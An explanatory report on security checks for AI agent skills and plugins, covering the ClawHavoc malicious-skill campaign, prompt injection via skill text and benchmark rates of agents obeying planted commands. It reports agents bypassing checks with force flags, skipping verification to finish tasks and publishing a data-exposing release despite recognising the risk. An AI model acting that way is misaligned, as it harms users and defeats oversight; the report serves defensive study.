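# Mandatory security checks when AI agents install plugins and skills

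## What agent skills and plugins are, and what happens when one is installed

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command shell and a file system, that it uses to act for a user. Agents gain new abilities through packages written by other people. Skills are folders of instructions, and plugins bundle skills with other software. Users install these packages from public catalogues, often without knowing the author, and an installed package works through whatever access the agent already has to the machine and the user's accounts. Installation is therefore an obvious point for a security check, which is mandatory if neither the agent nor the package can skip it.

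### Skills, plugins and marketplaces

Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025 as an open specification, and other makers of agents took it up. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found support for skills in nine of them. A skill is a folder that holds at least one file, SKILL.md. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the document that defines the format, requires two fields at the top of that file, a name and a description, and leaves the text below them entirely to the author. A complete skill can be as short as this:

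```markdown
---
name: meeting-notes
description: Turns rough meeting notes into a summary with action
  items. Use when the user supplies notes from a meeting.
---

1. Read the notes from start to finish.
2. Write a summary of at most five sentences.
3. List each action item with the person responsible.
4. Run scripts/check_dates.py to find deadlines on a weekend.
5. Save the result as summary.md beside the original file.
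```

The model uses the description to judge when the skill is relevant, and the numbered lines are its instructions. Line 4 refers to a small program that the agent runs through its shell. The program is in the skill's scripts folder. The skill's main folder may also hold reference documents and templates.

An agent needs more than instructions to connect to a company's database or source code. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) explains that these connections run through servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for discovering and calling outside tools. A plugin packages skills and MCP servers together. Each client, the program that runs the agent, used to have its own plugin layout, so plugin authors kept a separate copy for each. On 6 August 2026, maintainers from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel published a common format, version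 1.0.0 of the Agent Plugins specification. It defines a plugin as a directory with a manifest called plugin.json, a folder of skills, and a file listing MCP servers, some of which the client starts as programs on the user's machine. Clients may add other parts, such as hooks, which are commands that run at set moments in the agent's work. Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins 1.0.0* lists ChatGPT and Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Kiro and VS Code as supporting the format at launch.

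A marketplace, or registry, is a catalogue from which people install skills and plugins. Some publishers are well-known companies. *@skills* (2026), which crawled public repositories in July 2026, found official collections of 138 skills from AWS and 92 from Google. Many skills never pass through a catalogue. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the format has no central registry or package manager, and that developers reuse skills by copying folders from one repository to another.

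### An installation, step by step

OpenClaw is an open-source agent with a marketplace called ClawHub. SC Media reported that the agent quickly became popular as a personal and professional assistant. The manual for its installer, OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*, describes a fairly full sequence, so it is a useful example of the steps an installation can include.

1. Find the package. The user searches ClawHub or already knows the skill's name.
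2. Resolve the version. The installer turns the name into one exact release. For certain skills hosted on GitHub, ClawHub supplies a specific commit, which is one recorded state of the files.
3. Download the files. For skills from the community, OpenClaw first looks up the release's trust record on ClawHub and refuses a release marked malicious or blocked.
4. Stage them. The files wait in a place from which the agent does not load skills.
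5. Check them. The operator, the person or organisation that configures the machine, can set an install policy: a program that examines the staged files and allows the installation, warns about it or blocks it.
6. Copy the folder into place, either in one agent's workspace or in a directory that all agents on the machine share.
7. Enable the skill. OpenClaw's *Skills*, a companion page of the manual, treats a skill as eligible unless someone has disabled it or something it needs is missing, so this step usually takes care of itself.
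8. Load it into the model's context, the text the model works from. OpenClaw writes the name, description and location of every eligible skill into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's messages.

Under the Agent Skills format, an agent loads a skill in stages. The skill's name and description, about 100 tokens (word fragments), enter the context at startup. The agent loads the full SKILL.md only when it decides that a task calls for it, and opens the remaining files as needed. A skill's full instructions may therefore go unused for weeks until a request matches its description, although the description is in the model's context from the first session.

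Installing a skill requires only copying its files and loading them. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) states that "Installation is a copy", since the skill is active once a user places its directory where the agent looks for it. A user who knows that location doesn't need an installer. OpenClaw's installer also supports direct copying from a Git repository or a local folder, after confirming that SKILL.md has a description and is not too large. An install policy covers these routes too, but only if an operator has set one. In April 2026, GitHub launched a one-line command that installs a skill from a repository (GitHub, 2026). Much of the information an installer needs is where each agent looks for skills. *@skills* found that, of the 75 agents in a community installer's list, 19 look in a shared location and the other 56 look in 53 different vendor-specific locations.

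The Agent Plugins standard requires clients to reject a plugin with an invalid manifest and to refuse file paths that lead outside the plugin's folder, but it states that these rules do not sandbox the programs a plugin starts. *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* (Hou, Wang and Blount, 2026), Google's announcement of its support for the standard, says that version 1 defines no install mechanism, permission model or way to verify where a package came from. It calls this the right decision because code editors, command-line tools and managed company platforms have different responsibilities to their users. That is a fair argument for keeping a packaging format small, but it means that one client may check a plugin strictly while another doesn't check it at all. A plugin's conformity with the standard is therefore no evidence that it is safe.

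### What installation grants

Once the folder is in place, the agent follows its text as instructions and runs its scripts as programs. Both use the shell, files, network connection and credentials that the agent already has. According to Pandey and colleagues, the session gains no new privileges, but the skill gains lasting authority to direct the agent without the user confirming each action.

Computer security has older terms for this arrangement. Ambient authority is the power a program has because of the account or session it runs in, without having to ask for it. A confused deputy is a program that another party induces to misuse its legitimate authority. OpenClaw's handling of secrets is a small example of ambient authority. When a user configures an access key for a skill, OpenClaw puts the key in the environment of the agent's own process for the length of a run, rather than in a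 compartment reserved for that skill.

Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, makes a stronger claim than Pandey and colleagues. It argues that installing a skill hands over complete control of the agent's identity, because nothing isolates the skill's logic from the agent's authority. That is true of an agent with broad access and few restrictions, but less true of one that runs in a container without credentials. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), a study of ClawHub, makes the general point that the same skill text can carry different capabilities on different hosts. How much authority a skill gets depends on the agent's configuration, which the skill's author does not control and the person installing the skill may not remember in detail.

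Many skills use much of this authority. Pandey and colleagues had a language model read the complete files of 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. It found evidence that half could run shell commands, 35 percent could read files, 31 percent could write files, 31 percent could send data over the network, and 13 percent could access credentials. Xiong and Zhang searched the text of 64,324 ClawHub skills for patterns that suggest these capabilities and got higher figures, with 58 percent for shell commands and 57 percent for network access. Their rules count a web address in the text as a sign of network access, which probably explains some of the difference. Both sets of figures are based on evidence in the files, and most of these capabilities are ordinary. The meeting-notes skill above would count as using the shell and writing a file.

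A user can learn little of this from the skill's own declarations. The format's optional allowed-tools field names tools that the agent may use without asking. It does not restrict the agent's use of other tools, though it looks like a list of permissions. Of the 6,061 skills whose header Pandey and colleagues could parse, 770 declared anything in the field, and 59 percent of those understated what their files could do.

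### How a skill differs from a software library

For decades, programmers have installed strangers' code from registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. As with a skill, a software library's code runs with the user's permissions, its author can publish a changed version at any time, and few users read it before they install it. The lessons from malicious libraries therefore also apply to the scripts in a skill's folder.

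A library acts only through code, but a skill can also act through its written instructions. Xiong and Zhang observe that a skill may carry little or no code and still produce real effects through the agent that reads it. In the meeting-notes example, the agent writes summary.md with its own tools, following the instruction on line 5, and no program in the package does this. An inspection confined to code would find the date script and miss the instruction. A library also runs only where a programmer has written a call to it, while a skill comes into use when a model selects it because its description appears to fit the task, even if the user never mentioned the skill.

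Instructions in text also create a risk of prompt injection, in which an agent follows text in material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. The text is usually a command hidden in a web page or an email. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, describes a case closer to skills, in which a model reads the description of an MCP tool as trusted context, so a malicious description can steer the model's behaviour. Skills are harder still to handle because the agent is supposed to follow the commands in them, whereas obeying a command in an email is a mistake. A blanket rule against following instructions from outside sources would protect the agent but make every skill useless. A person or an automated check has to judge the particular instructions, preferably before the agent reads them as its own.

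### The number of skills

The amount of skill text to check has grown very fast. Pandey and colleagues cite crawls of one marketplace that found 15,082 skills in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later. *Skill Roulette* (2026) cites another count, in which a marketplace grew from 2,179 listings to 40,285 in 20 days. In July 2026 Destefanis and colleagues collected 3,797,117 SKILL.md files from 282,200 public GitHub repositories. About half were copies, which left 1,877,981 distinct texts. These counts measure different things, so they do not form a single series, and a file in a repository may not be a skill that anyone uses.

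Xiong and Zhang found 33,399 skills in the ClawHub registry on 20 March 2026, 65,175 on 22 June and 68,096 on 14 July. The creation of new listings peaked in March. The top tenth of skills accounted for 47 percent of downloads, though the median skill still had 515. About 78 percent of the June listings had neither a star nor a comment, so a person deciding whether to install one of them could not see any earlier user's opinion. Xiong and Zhang add that a registry with a fixed review budget can examine a smaller share of its skills in depth as the total rises.

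### ClawHavoc

In early February 2026, the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, which was less than a tenth of its March size. It found 341 of them malicious, about 12 percent, and traced 335 to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Koi's researcher Oren Yomtov did the audit with the help of an OpenClaw agent and validated each finding. The malicious skills were disguised as things people were likely to want, including 111 as cryptocurrency tools, 57 as YouTube utilities and 28 as automatic updaters.

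The main campaign delivered information-stealing software to Windows and Mac computers. The Mac version could take saved passwords, browser data, Telegram sessions, documents, keys for remote servers, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Of the six malicious skills outside the campaign, two gave an attacker live control of the machine, and one stole the credentials from the agent's configuration file. Koi counted packages, so its numbers do not measure how many people lost anything.

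Koi sells protection against such packages, but The Hacker News (2026) reported that another group, OpenSourceMalware, had flagged the same campaign. It also noted that ClawHub let anyone upload skills by default. By 16 February Koi had raised its count to 824, in a marketplace that had grown past 10,700 skills. *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese security company Antiy, later counted at least 1,184 malicious skills that had appeared on ClawHub. A share of 12 percent is high even for this field. Pandey and colleagues found a threat verdict on about one in twenty skills in their sample from two marketplaces.

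Koi's remedy for users was Clawdex, a skill that an agent could install from ClawHub and use to look up other skills in Koi's database before installing them. Nothing required the agent to do this. On 16 February, Koi reported new kinds of malicious package, including fake security scanners.

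## What makes a security check mandatory

Like Clawdex, several other scanners on ClawHub run only when an agent decides to use them, even though their developers describe them as mandatory. The definition of "mandatory" should not depend on how firmly an instruction is worded.

A security check is mandatory for a given party if that party has no way to run a package that the check has not examined or has refused. A scanner that examines every package but lets the user dismiss its verdict does not meet this definition. Neither does a scanner whose refusals are final but which covers only one of several ways to install. Running a skill includes loading its text into the model's context, because an agent can act on instructions as soon as it reads them.

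### Mandatory for whom

A definition of a mandatory check is incomplete unless it names the party the check binds. Four parties matter when an agent installs a skill: the agent, the user who wants the skill, the operator who configures the machine, and the publisher who wrote the package. If an operator sets up an installer to require an approved scan before the agent can install anything, but can still turn the scan off, the scan is mandatory for the agent and optional for the operator. On a personal laptop, the user and the operator are usually the same person, so a check that binds the agent may not bind any human.

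Computer security has long used "mandatory" in this relative way. The people a mandatory rule governs cannot change it, though somebody else always can. NIST, the US standards agency, gives military secrecy as an example of mandatory access control. The owner of a document does not decide who holds a top-secret clearance and cannot downgrade a top-secret document to secret. The glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines the opposite term, "discretionary", as describing controls that an object's creator may change.

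A company can make a security check mandatory for some staff and exempt others. JFrog sells software that companies use to store and distribute packages, and its skills registry assigns roles to project members. According to JFrog's *Govern the Skills Registry*, an ordinary member must publish an unknown skill to the registry and wait for a successful scan before using it. A member with the Model Developer role can try to use an unknown skill directly, which triggers a scan and a review against the company's policies. A member with the Model Governor role can use the skill at once, with no scan or policy check, so the check is mandatory for everyone else on the project. An agent working under a governor's account presumably gets the same exemption, because it acts with that person's authority.

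Publishers must pass a security check only where a catalogue reviews packages before listing them. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI ran from 2023 to 2024, required review by both software and people before a plugin entered the store. They found that the major community marketplaces for skills require no security review before publication. Even if one did, publishers could still offer the same skill folder on GitHub without passing that review.

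### Checks that fall short of a hard gate

The weakest kind of check is a scan whose result an installer or website only displays. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* describes audits of more than 60,000 skills by three security companies. The results appear on each skill's page, and the installer shows them before it adds a skill. Vercel also hides skills flagged as malicious from search results and its leaderboard, and warns anyone who opens their pages directly. These measures probably deter many people, but the announcement describes no step that blocks installation.

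A recommendation adds advice to the result. The scanner in skills.sh's *claw-skill-guard* can print "DO NOT INSTALL", followed by a note that users who trust the author and understand the flagged commands may proceed with caution. A warning goes further if it pauses the installation until someone confirms. If only a human can confirm, the warning can prevent the agent from continuing on its own, but the human can still choose to proceed.

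A check that is on by default is harder to classify because whether it is mandatory depends on who can turn it off. JFrog's *Get Started with the Skills Registry* says that the repositories JFrog creates automatically for a project use its scanner, Xray, from the start. In these repositories, a skill cannot be installed before Xray scans it. In a repository without Xray, an unscanned skill stays installable indefinitely. The check is therefore mandatory for a developer who cannot change the repository's settings or use another repository, but only a default for the administrator, who can change those settings.

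A hard gate makes approval a condition of installation. The security company Corgea marks each skill in its registry as pending, approved, rejected or failed (meaning the review could not finish). Users can see a skill in any state, but the installation service supplies the contents of approved versions only. This is a hard gate for everyone who installs through Corgea, but it is mandatory for an employee's agent only if the agent cannot get skills from anywhere else.

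### The reference monitor

The theory behind these distinctions goes back at least to 1972, when the US Air Force asked a panel of specialists how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. The resulting report, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), concentrates on a malicious user who already has legitimate access to the machine and can run programs on it. A malicious skill that a user has installed is in much the same position.

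Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs with a list of what the user may do. It must meet three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a mechanism that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If the system suspends the monitor for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards.
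- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

Anderson applied these requirements to a real system, the Honeywell 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either. At 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was far too large to verify, and several teams had broken into it, so it was not tamperproof.

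The rule about exempt programs applies to installers. If an automatic updater is allowed to replace an installed skill without a new scan, the updater is part of the security check, and anyone who can influence the updater can influence the check. JFrog's Model Governors are also part of the check, so their accounts need as much protection as the scanner.

NIST's current catalogue of security controls repeats Anderson's requirements almost word for word, although none of its standard baselines includes them (CSF Tools, *AC-25*). *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) grades common defences for agents against the three requirements and finds that rules written in an agent's system prompt meet none of them. Such a rule is not always in force, because the model may not follow it. It is not tamper-proof, because untrusted text in the model's input can override it. It is not verifiable,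 because its effect depends on a neural network that nobody can fully inspect.

Moving the check outside the model is necessary, but Li, Huang and colleagues show that it is not enough. They asked the coding agent Gemini CLI to write a file outside its permitted folder, something its file tool does not allow. The agent wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused. The file tool's check worked correctly each time, but it covered only that tool.

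### Complete mediation and fail-safe defaults

In *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the first part of their paper, Saltzer and Schroeder turned ideas like Anderson's into eight principles for designers. One of these, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. It applies during normal operation and also during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when designers are more likely to forget it. They were also sceptical of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the facts behind that result may have changed. An installation check always relies on a remembered result to some extent, because it inspects a skill once and the agent may use that skill for months.

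Mediation is complete only if nothing can bypass the mechanism. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on binding commitments for AI agents, requires that the agent have no way to act except through the mechanism, and relies on isolation to ensure this. For skills, isolation could mean that the agent cannot write to any folder it loads them from.

Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system should refuse access unless there is a reason to permit it, including when nobody has made a decision. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the principle to E. Glaser, who later chaired Anderson's panel. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates it with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency.

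Saltzer and Schroeder argue for fail-safe defaults, which deny access unless it is explicitly permitted, because people are more likely to notice the resulting mistakes. If a system lets in only approved items, a mistake usually shuts out something legitimate, and somebody soon complains. If it lets in everything except known threats, a mistake usually lets a threat through, and normal use may never reveal it. A marketplace that blocks only skills marked malicious has this weakness, since a new malicious skill hasn't been marked yet.

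These requirements become fairly concrete questions when applied to installing a skill. Anderson's "always invoked" requirement and complete mediation overlap, but it is useful to ask separately whether anyone can suspend the check and whether a skill can be installed in some other way that avoids it.

| Requirement | Question to ask about an installer |
|---|---|
| Always invoked | Does the check run on every installation and update, and can anyone it governs suspend it? |
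| Tamper-proof | Can the agent or the package change the check, its settings or its recorded verdict? |
| Small enough to verify | Can a reviewer read all the code that decides whether an installation proceeds? |
| Complete mediation | Does a skill copied from a folder or bundled in a plugin face the same check as one from the marketplace? |
| Fail-safe defaults | Does a package stay out if its scan is pending, has crashed or never started? |

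Few products could answer all five questions well. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) judged that least privilege had become a staple of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". It would therefore be unreasonable to dismiss every incomplete check as worthless, but operators should know which routes their checks leave open.

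### A skill that orders the agent to scan

ClawHub's *Skill Scan* describes a scanner that is itself a skill. The scanner's instructions call a scan "MANDATORY" before the agent installs any skill the user has not written or reviewed. During setup, the agent asks the user to choose automatic or manual scanning. If the user chooses automatic, the agent adds a section to AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions it reads in every session. The section calls the scanning rule non-negotiable and tells the agent to "never skip the scan".

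This is a rule in a prompt, so it fails all three of Anderson's requirements for the reasons that Li, Huang and colleagues give. It fails complete mediation for a further reason, which is that the section in AGENTS.md covers only skills from ClawHub. The scanner also returns the same exit code for medium, high and critical risk, so the model must interpret the report to decide whether to ask the user or refuse.

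ClawHub's automated review rated the skill suspicious, with medium confidence, partly because it makes lasting changes to the agent's instructions. The review advised users to prefer scanning on demand. This concern is reasonable even for a security tool, because a malicious skill could use the same wording to gain lasting control over what the agent installs.

Other scanners have the same problem. ClawHub's review of Clawhub Skill Scanner notes that the scanner's documentation repeatedly calls the scan mandatory, but nothing in its metadata enforces this. The claw-skill-guard author acknowledges that the skill "can't force itself to run", but the recommended fix is only to add another paragraph to AGENTS.md.

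### A script with a force flag

ClawHub's *Safe Install* describes a program that runs checks itself as well as instructing the agent. It checks a skill's source against a list, rejects files that match forbidden patterns, runs the ClawShield scanner, and then classifies the skill as safe, "caution" or "avoid". It installs safe skills directly, requires interactive approval or the flag `--yes` for "caution" skills, and requires `--force` for "avoid" skills.

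Within this program the scan always runs, which is an improvement on a rule in a prompt. But an agent with a shell can override a refusal by adding the flag to the command. If the program accepted the flag only from a human, through a channel the agent couldn't use, only the user could override a refusal. Whether the user should be able to do so is a separate question about the rights of owners.

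Safe Install also does not provide complete mediation. According to its documentation, it adds a layer of control and does not replace OpenClaw's own installation process. An agent can therefore install through that process without running the script.

### A policy that does not block yet

JFrog's registry is a more difficult case because it has most of the parts of a hard gate. Administrators can write policies that block malicious skills or allow only those on a list, and the software can refuse a skill when an agent invokes it. But enforcement is a preview feature. Until a primary administrator switches it on in the account settings, people can create and view policies, but the policies won't block any skills. JFrog's *Manage Skill Policies* states this prominently, but further down it also states that a new policy takes effect immediately.

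With the preview off, the system fails both the "always invoked" and fail-safe defaults requirements, since its initial state is to allow. A manager who sees a list of policies on the screen could easily believe they are in force. Scanning is enabled separately. Xray's AI-based scan does not run, and skills remain unscanned, until the company has signed an addendum to its contract.

With both switches on, the policies bind developers more firmly than Skill Scan or Safe Install can, but JFrog documents a gap it cannot close by itself. The code editor Cursor loads a skill's full text into the conversation as soon as the skill is available, whatever its scan or policy status. JFrog can block the invocation, but the instructions are already in the model's context. JFrog advises users to start a new chat if they need to keep that text out. Blocking execution would be enough for an ordinary program,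 but complete mediation of a skill has to cover reading it as well.

### Enforcement and detection

All of these tests concern enforcement (whether anyone can skip the check or ignore its refusal), not detection (whether the verdict is right). An operator could make enforcement much stronger by having the installer run Skill Scan's program, with no way to install without it, but the scanner would still miss the same threats.

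Skill Scan misses some threats. A second review page, also titled ClawHub's *Skill Scan*, reports that the project documents three known cases of threats that it scores as low risk, and warns users not to treat a low score as a guarantee. Detection can also produce false positives. Eight of the 64 security vendors on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged Skill Scan itself as malicious, possibly because the package contains samples of malicious code for testing.

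Suppose a scanner recognises 90 percent of malicious packages but runs on only half of installations. If malicious packages are spread evenly across installations, it stops 45 percent of them. Making the scanner perfect would raise that to 50 percent, while running the original scanner on every installation would raise it to 90 percent. In practice, the packages are unlikely to be spread evenly, because an attacker who knows of an unchecked route can direct victims to it. The scanner may then check almost none of that attacker's packages, however good it is at recognising them.

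Detection and enforcement need different evidence. Researchers can estimate a scanner's detection rate by running it on samples. Enforcement depends on the design, so someone has to trace every route by which a package can reach the agent. Tests alone cannot establish enforcement. Anderson noted that when a team of hired attackers fails to break into a system, the only safe conclusion is that its security is unknown.

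Separating the scanner from the code that enforces its verdicts also makes Anderson's requirement for a small mechanism more realistic. A scanner built on a language model is much too complex to verify, but the enforcement code can be short because it only has to confirm that an approval exists for the files and refuse them otherwise. Reviewers can examine all of that code even if they can't explain every verdict. Anderson's monitor checked a list that a human authority had already approved, which made its task easier in one respect. His theory does not cover what to do when the list is partly guesswork.

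A hard gate has to allow or block installation based on such guesses. JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills* defines "suspicious" behaviour as behaviour that may be malicious or benign depending on context the scanner does not have. JFrog's registry blocks suspicious skills as well as malicious ones, which follows the principle of fail-safe defaults but will also shut out some honest authors. A false alarm from an advisory scanner takes the user a few minutes to read, but one at a hard gate leaves the user without the skill until someone with the authority to do so grants an exception.

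## Why the agent should not decide whether the check runs

There are two arguments against letting the agent decide whether to scan a package, one that depends on hostile authors and one that applies even if every author is honest. An operator might still prefer this approach because a hard gate sometimes shuts out honest authors, whereas a careful agent could scan a package when it looks doubtful and weigh the result in context.

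### The argument from malicious content

1. An agent that installs a package reads text that the package's author controls.
2. Such text can change what the agent does.
3. If the agent decides whether to run the check or obey its result, the text can change that decision too.
4. Authors of malicious packages have the most reason to write text with this effect.

A check left to the agent's discretion is therefore least effective against malicious packages, the ones it is meant to stop. This is true as long as agents skip or ignore the check more often for malicious packages than for honest ones, even if agents are usually careful and most attacks fail.

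Premise 1 is hard to avoid. An agent looking for a skill compares names and descriptions in a catalogue, then often reads a README and setup steps to find out what else it must install. The skill's author wrote all of this text. Running a scanner before opening SKILL.md would help, but the agent would already have read the listing to choose the skill.

Attackers already use setup text. For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public registries and sharing platforms and found that 86.3 percent relied on a false prerequisite in the instructions. Two accounts had published 81 percent of the collection, so the figure may not hold for other attackers.

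### How often agents follow malicious skills

Two studies from 2026 measured the behaviour that premise 2 describes. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) started with 471 Linux attack commands from a public library that security teams use to test their defences. Six language models each wrote an innocent-looking description for every command, which produced 2,826 malicious skill files. The researchers placed each file in a code repository and asked an agent to review the available skills and build a simple web app. They tested Gemini CLI with gemini-3-flash and Qwen Code with qwen3-coder-plus, both of which could run commands without asking for approval.

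Gemini CLI complied with the planted command in 95.5 to 96.1 percent of completed runs, and Qwen Code in 71.6 to 74.0 percent. The lower figure in each range is the majority vote of three judging models, and the higher one corrects for a known error in their voting. The results hardly depended on which model had written the skill. The agents explicitly recognised a threat in only 1.99 percent of the 5,629 runs. When an attack failed, the agent had usually overlooked the command or gone on to build the web app.

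In this study, "success" meant that the agent said it intended to run the command or reported having run it. The researchers confirmed execution in only one run. They attribute this to a 120-second limit per run and a restrictive sandbox. The judging models' estimates of the success rate for Qwen Code ranged from 22 to 95 percent, although an estimate based on human labels for a sample of disputed runs was 70.9 percent. The study is therefore strong evidence that skill text can change what an agent sets out to do, but weaker evidence about how often harm would follow.

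*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) inserted malicious instructions into 23 otherwise legitimate skills and paired them with user tasks, making 202 test cases. Of the 71 instructions, 30 were ones no agent should ever follow, such as deleting all of a user's files. The other 41 were acceptable or harmful depending on the circumstances, such as sending a copy of a document to an outside server.

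The table gives results for the plainly harmful instructions. The second column of figures comes from a smaller set of instructions, so the two columns are not strictly comparable.

| Model | Followed the instruction in a single run | Followed it in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
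| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |

For the instructions that depended on circumstances, agents without a policy complied at rates from 41 percent for Haiku 4.5 to 79 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Schmotz and colleagues then added a rule to the system prompt that forbade the action. This reduced the average rate across three models from 46.8 to 26.1 percent. But if the attacker could also write part of the skill's description, the warned agents still complied 43.7 percent of the time, almost as often as unwarned agents had without the altered description. The description is in the model's context from the start of a session, so it may influence an agent before the agent considers scanning anything.

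Guo and colleagues provide some of the evidence of execution missing from Yang and colleagues' study. They had a coding agent load newly generated malicious skills in a sandbox that recorded system calls, and kept only the skills whose harmful behaviour occurred. Of the skills that used written instructions to cause harm, 75.8 percent passed this test. Their generator learned from its failures, so this figure reflects what a persistent attacker could build.

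### Advice to bypass the check

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Schmotz and colleagues report a test in which the text told an agent to skip a scan. The closest category in Yang and colleagues' study is commands meant to evade detection by security tools, which the two agents followed in 90.4 percent of runs. There is no obvious reason an instruction to skip a scan would work less well, particularly since it can look like ordinary installation advice.

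*Privateclaw Plugin Setup*, a skill listed on ClawHub that helps users install an OpenClaw plugin, already gives such advice. NVIDIA's scanner SkillSpector reported that the skill's instructions repeatedly use the flag `--dangerously-force-unsafe-install` and tell users to keep it on every manual install. The scanner found no accompanying warning. An agent that follows these steps turns off OpenClaw's safety check itself, so a skill's author can already influence the decision in premise 3 through the skill's text.

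The listing does not prove malice. ClawHub's audit calls the skill a coherent setup helper, and all 65 security vendors on VirusTotal rated it clean. An honest author might recommend the flag because a check wrongly blocks the plugin. If honest authors also advise bypassing the check, the agent cannot treat that advice as a sign of an attack.

Premise 4 is mainly about incentives. An attacker can add an extra sentence with almost no effort. A successful scan may stop the whole package, so the attacker has more to gain from avoiding it than an honest author, who gains only convenience. There is less evidence from real attacks for this premise, since Guo and colleagues found that attempts to subvert the agent's own instructions or controls were rare among their 703 skills. This is probably because few agents were running a check worth defeating. Attackers would have more reason to try if discretionary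 checks became common.

An operator might not notice the problem in the agent's records. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 packages are malicious, and that the agent scans 98 percent of the honest ones but only half of the malicious ones, because instructions in their text lead it to skip the rest. The log will show 956 scans. Coverage of nearly 96 percent looks reassuring, but the agent installed 25 malicious packages without scanning them.

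### Skipping a check without an attacker

An agent may also skip a check because the check is in its way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour in which a deployment command failed a preliminary check and the agent ran it again with a flag that skips verification. The account mentions no attacker. Anthropic generally attributes the incidents in the log to overeagerness, meaning that the model was trying to help but went further than the user intended.

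This case concerns a deployment, so applying it to skills is an inference, but the two situations are similar. Users usually ask for a result, such as a converted file or a working web page, and the agent installs a skill to produce it. If the scan is slow, crashes or raises a false alarm, it becomes an obstacle to the task, and an agent with a shell can usually find a way around it.

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong et al., 2026) gives examples of agents that prioritize completing a task over caution. The study tested 11 models on 212 software tasks that each contained a safety risk. In one task with an unsafe dependency, Claude Opus 4.8 restored an old version of a library and confirmed that it worked, but never checked whether it met the project's security requirements. The agent apparently considered the job done once the software worked.

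In other failures, the agent had recognised the danger. A user asked an agent running the model Kimi-K3 to publish a release that would let anyone download customer-support files without logging in. The model noted in its reasoning that this would expose sensitive data and considered pausing, but it concluded that its instructions to work autonomously ruled out asking for confirmation, and it published the release. In another run with the same instructions, the model decided that autonomy did not excuse bypassing safety judgement, and stopped.

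Those instructions came from the harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools and standing instructions. The harness here was OpenAI's Codex, which instructs the agent to keep working until it has completely resolved the request. That instruction is useful for long programming tasks, but it may also discourage an agent from stopping at a failed scan. Training a model to resist prompt injection would not solve this problem, because the instruction was not injected.

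### Newer models refuse many injections

Several of the models in these studies are now old, and some newer ones are much harder to mislead. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) describes an automated attack campaign against GitHub projects in February 2026. One of the projects used Claude Code to review proposed changes, and the attacker replaced Claude Code's standing instructions with malicious ones. Within 82 seconds, Claude Code had recognised the attempt, declined to follow the instructions and posted a warning. The attacker tried a subtler version 12 minutes later, and Claude Code detected that as well. According to Cohen, no other control across the campaign's six targets stopped an attack at the point of execution.

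Test results also support this. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios described in Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an evaluation that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks the agent's actions. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 5.83 percent of attempts under a comparable review mode, and in 19.03 percent with full access and no review.

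These results considerably weaken premise 2 for the Claude models tested, but they do not make it safe to leave the check to an agent. Even if future attacks resemble the ones in the test, zero successes in 72 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 4 percent. Attackers also adapt. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, relays a claim by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that he found an attack on auto mode that works 80 percent of the time. In addition, the tests covered hostile text in places such as web pages, where a malicious command is easier to recognise than in a skill.

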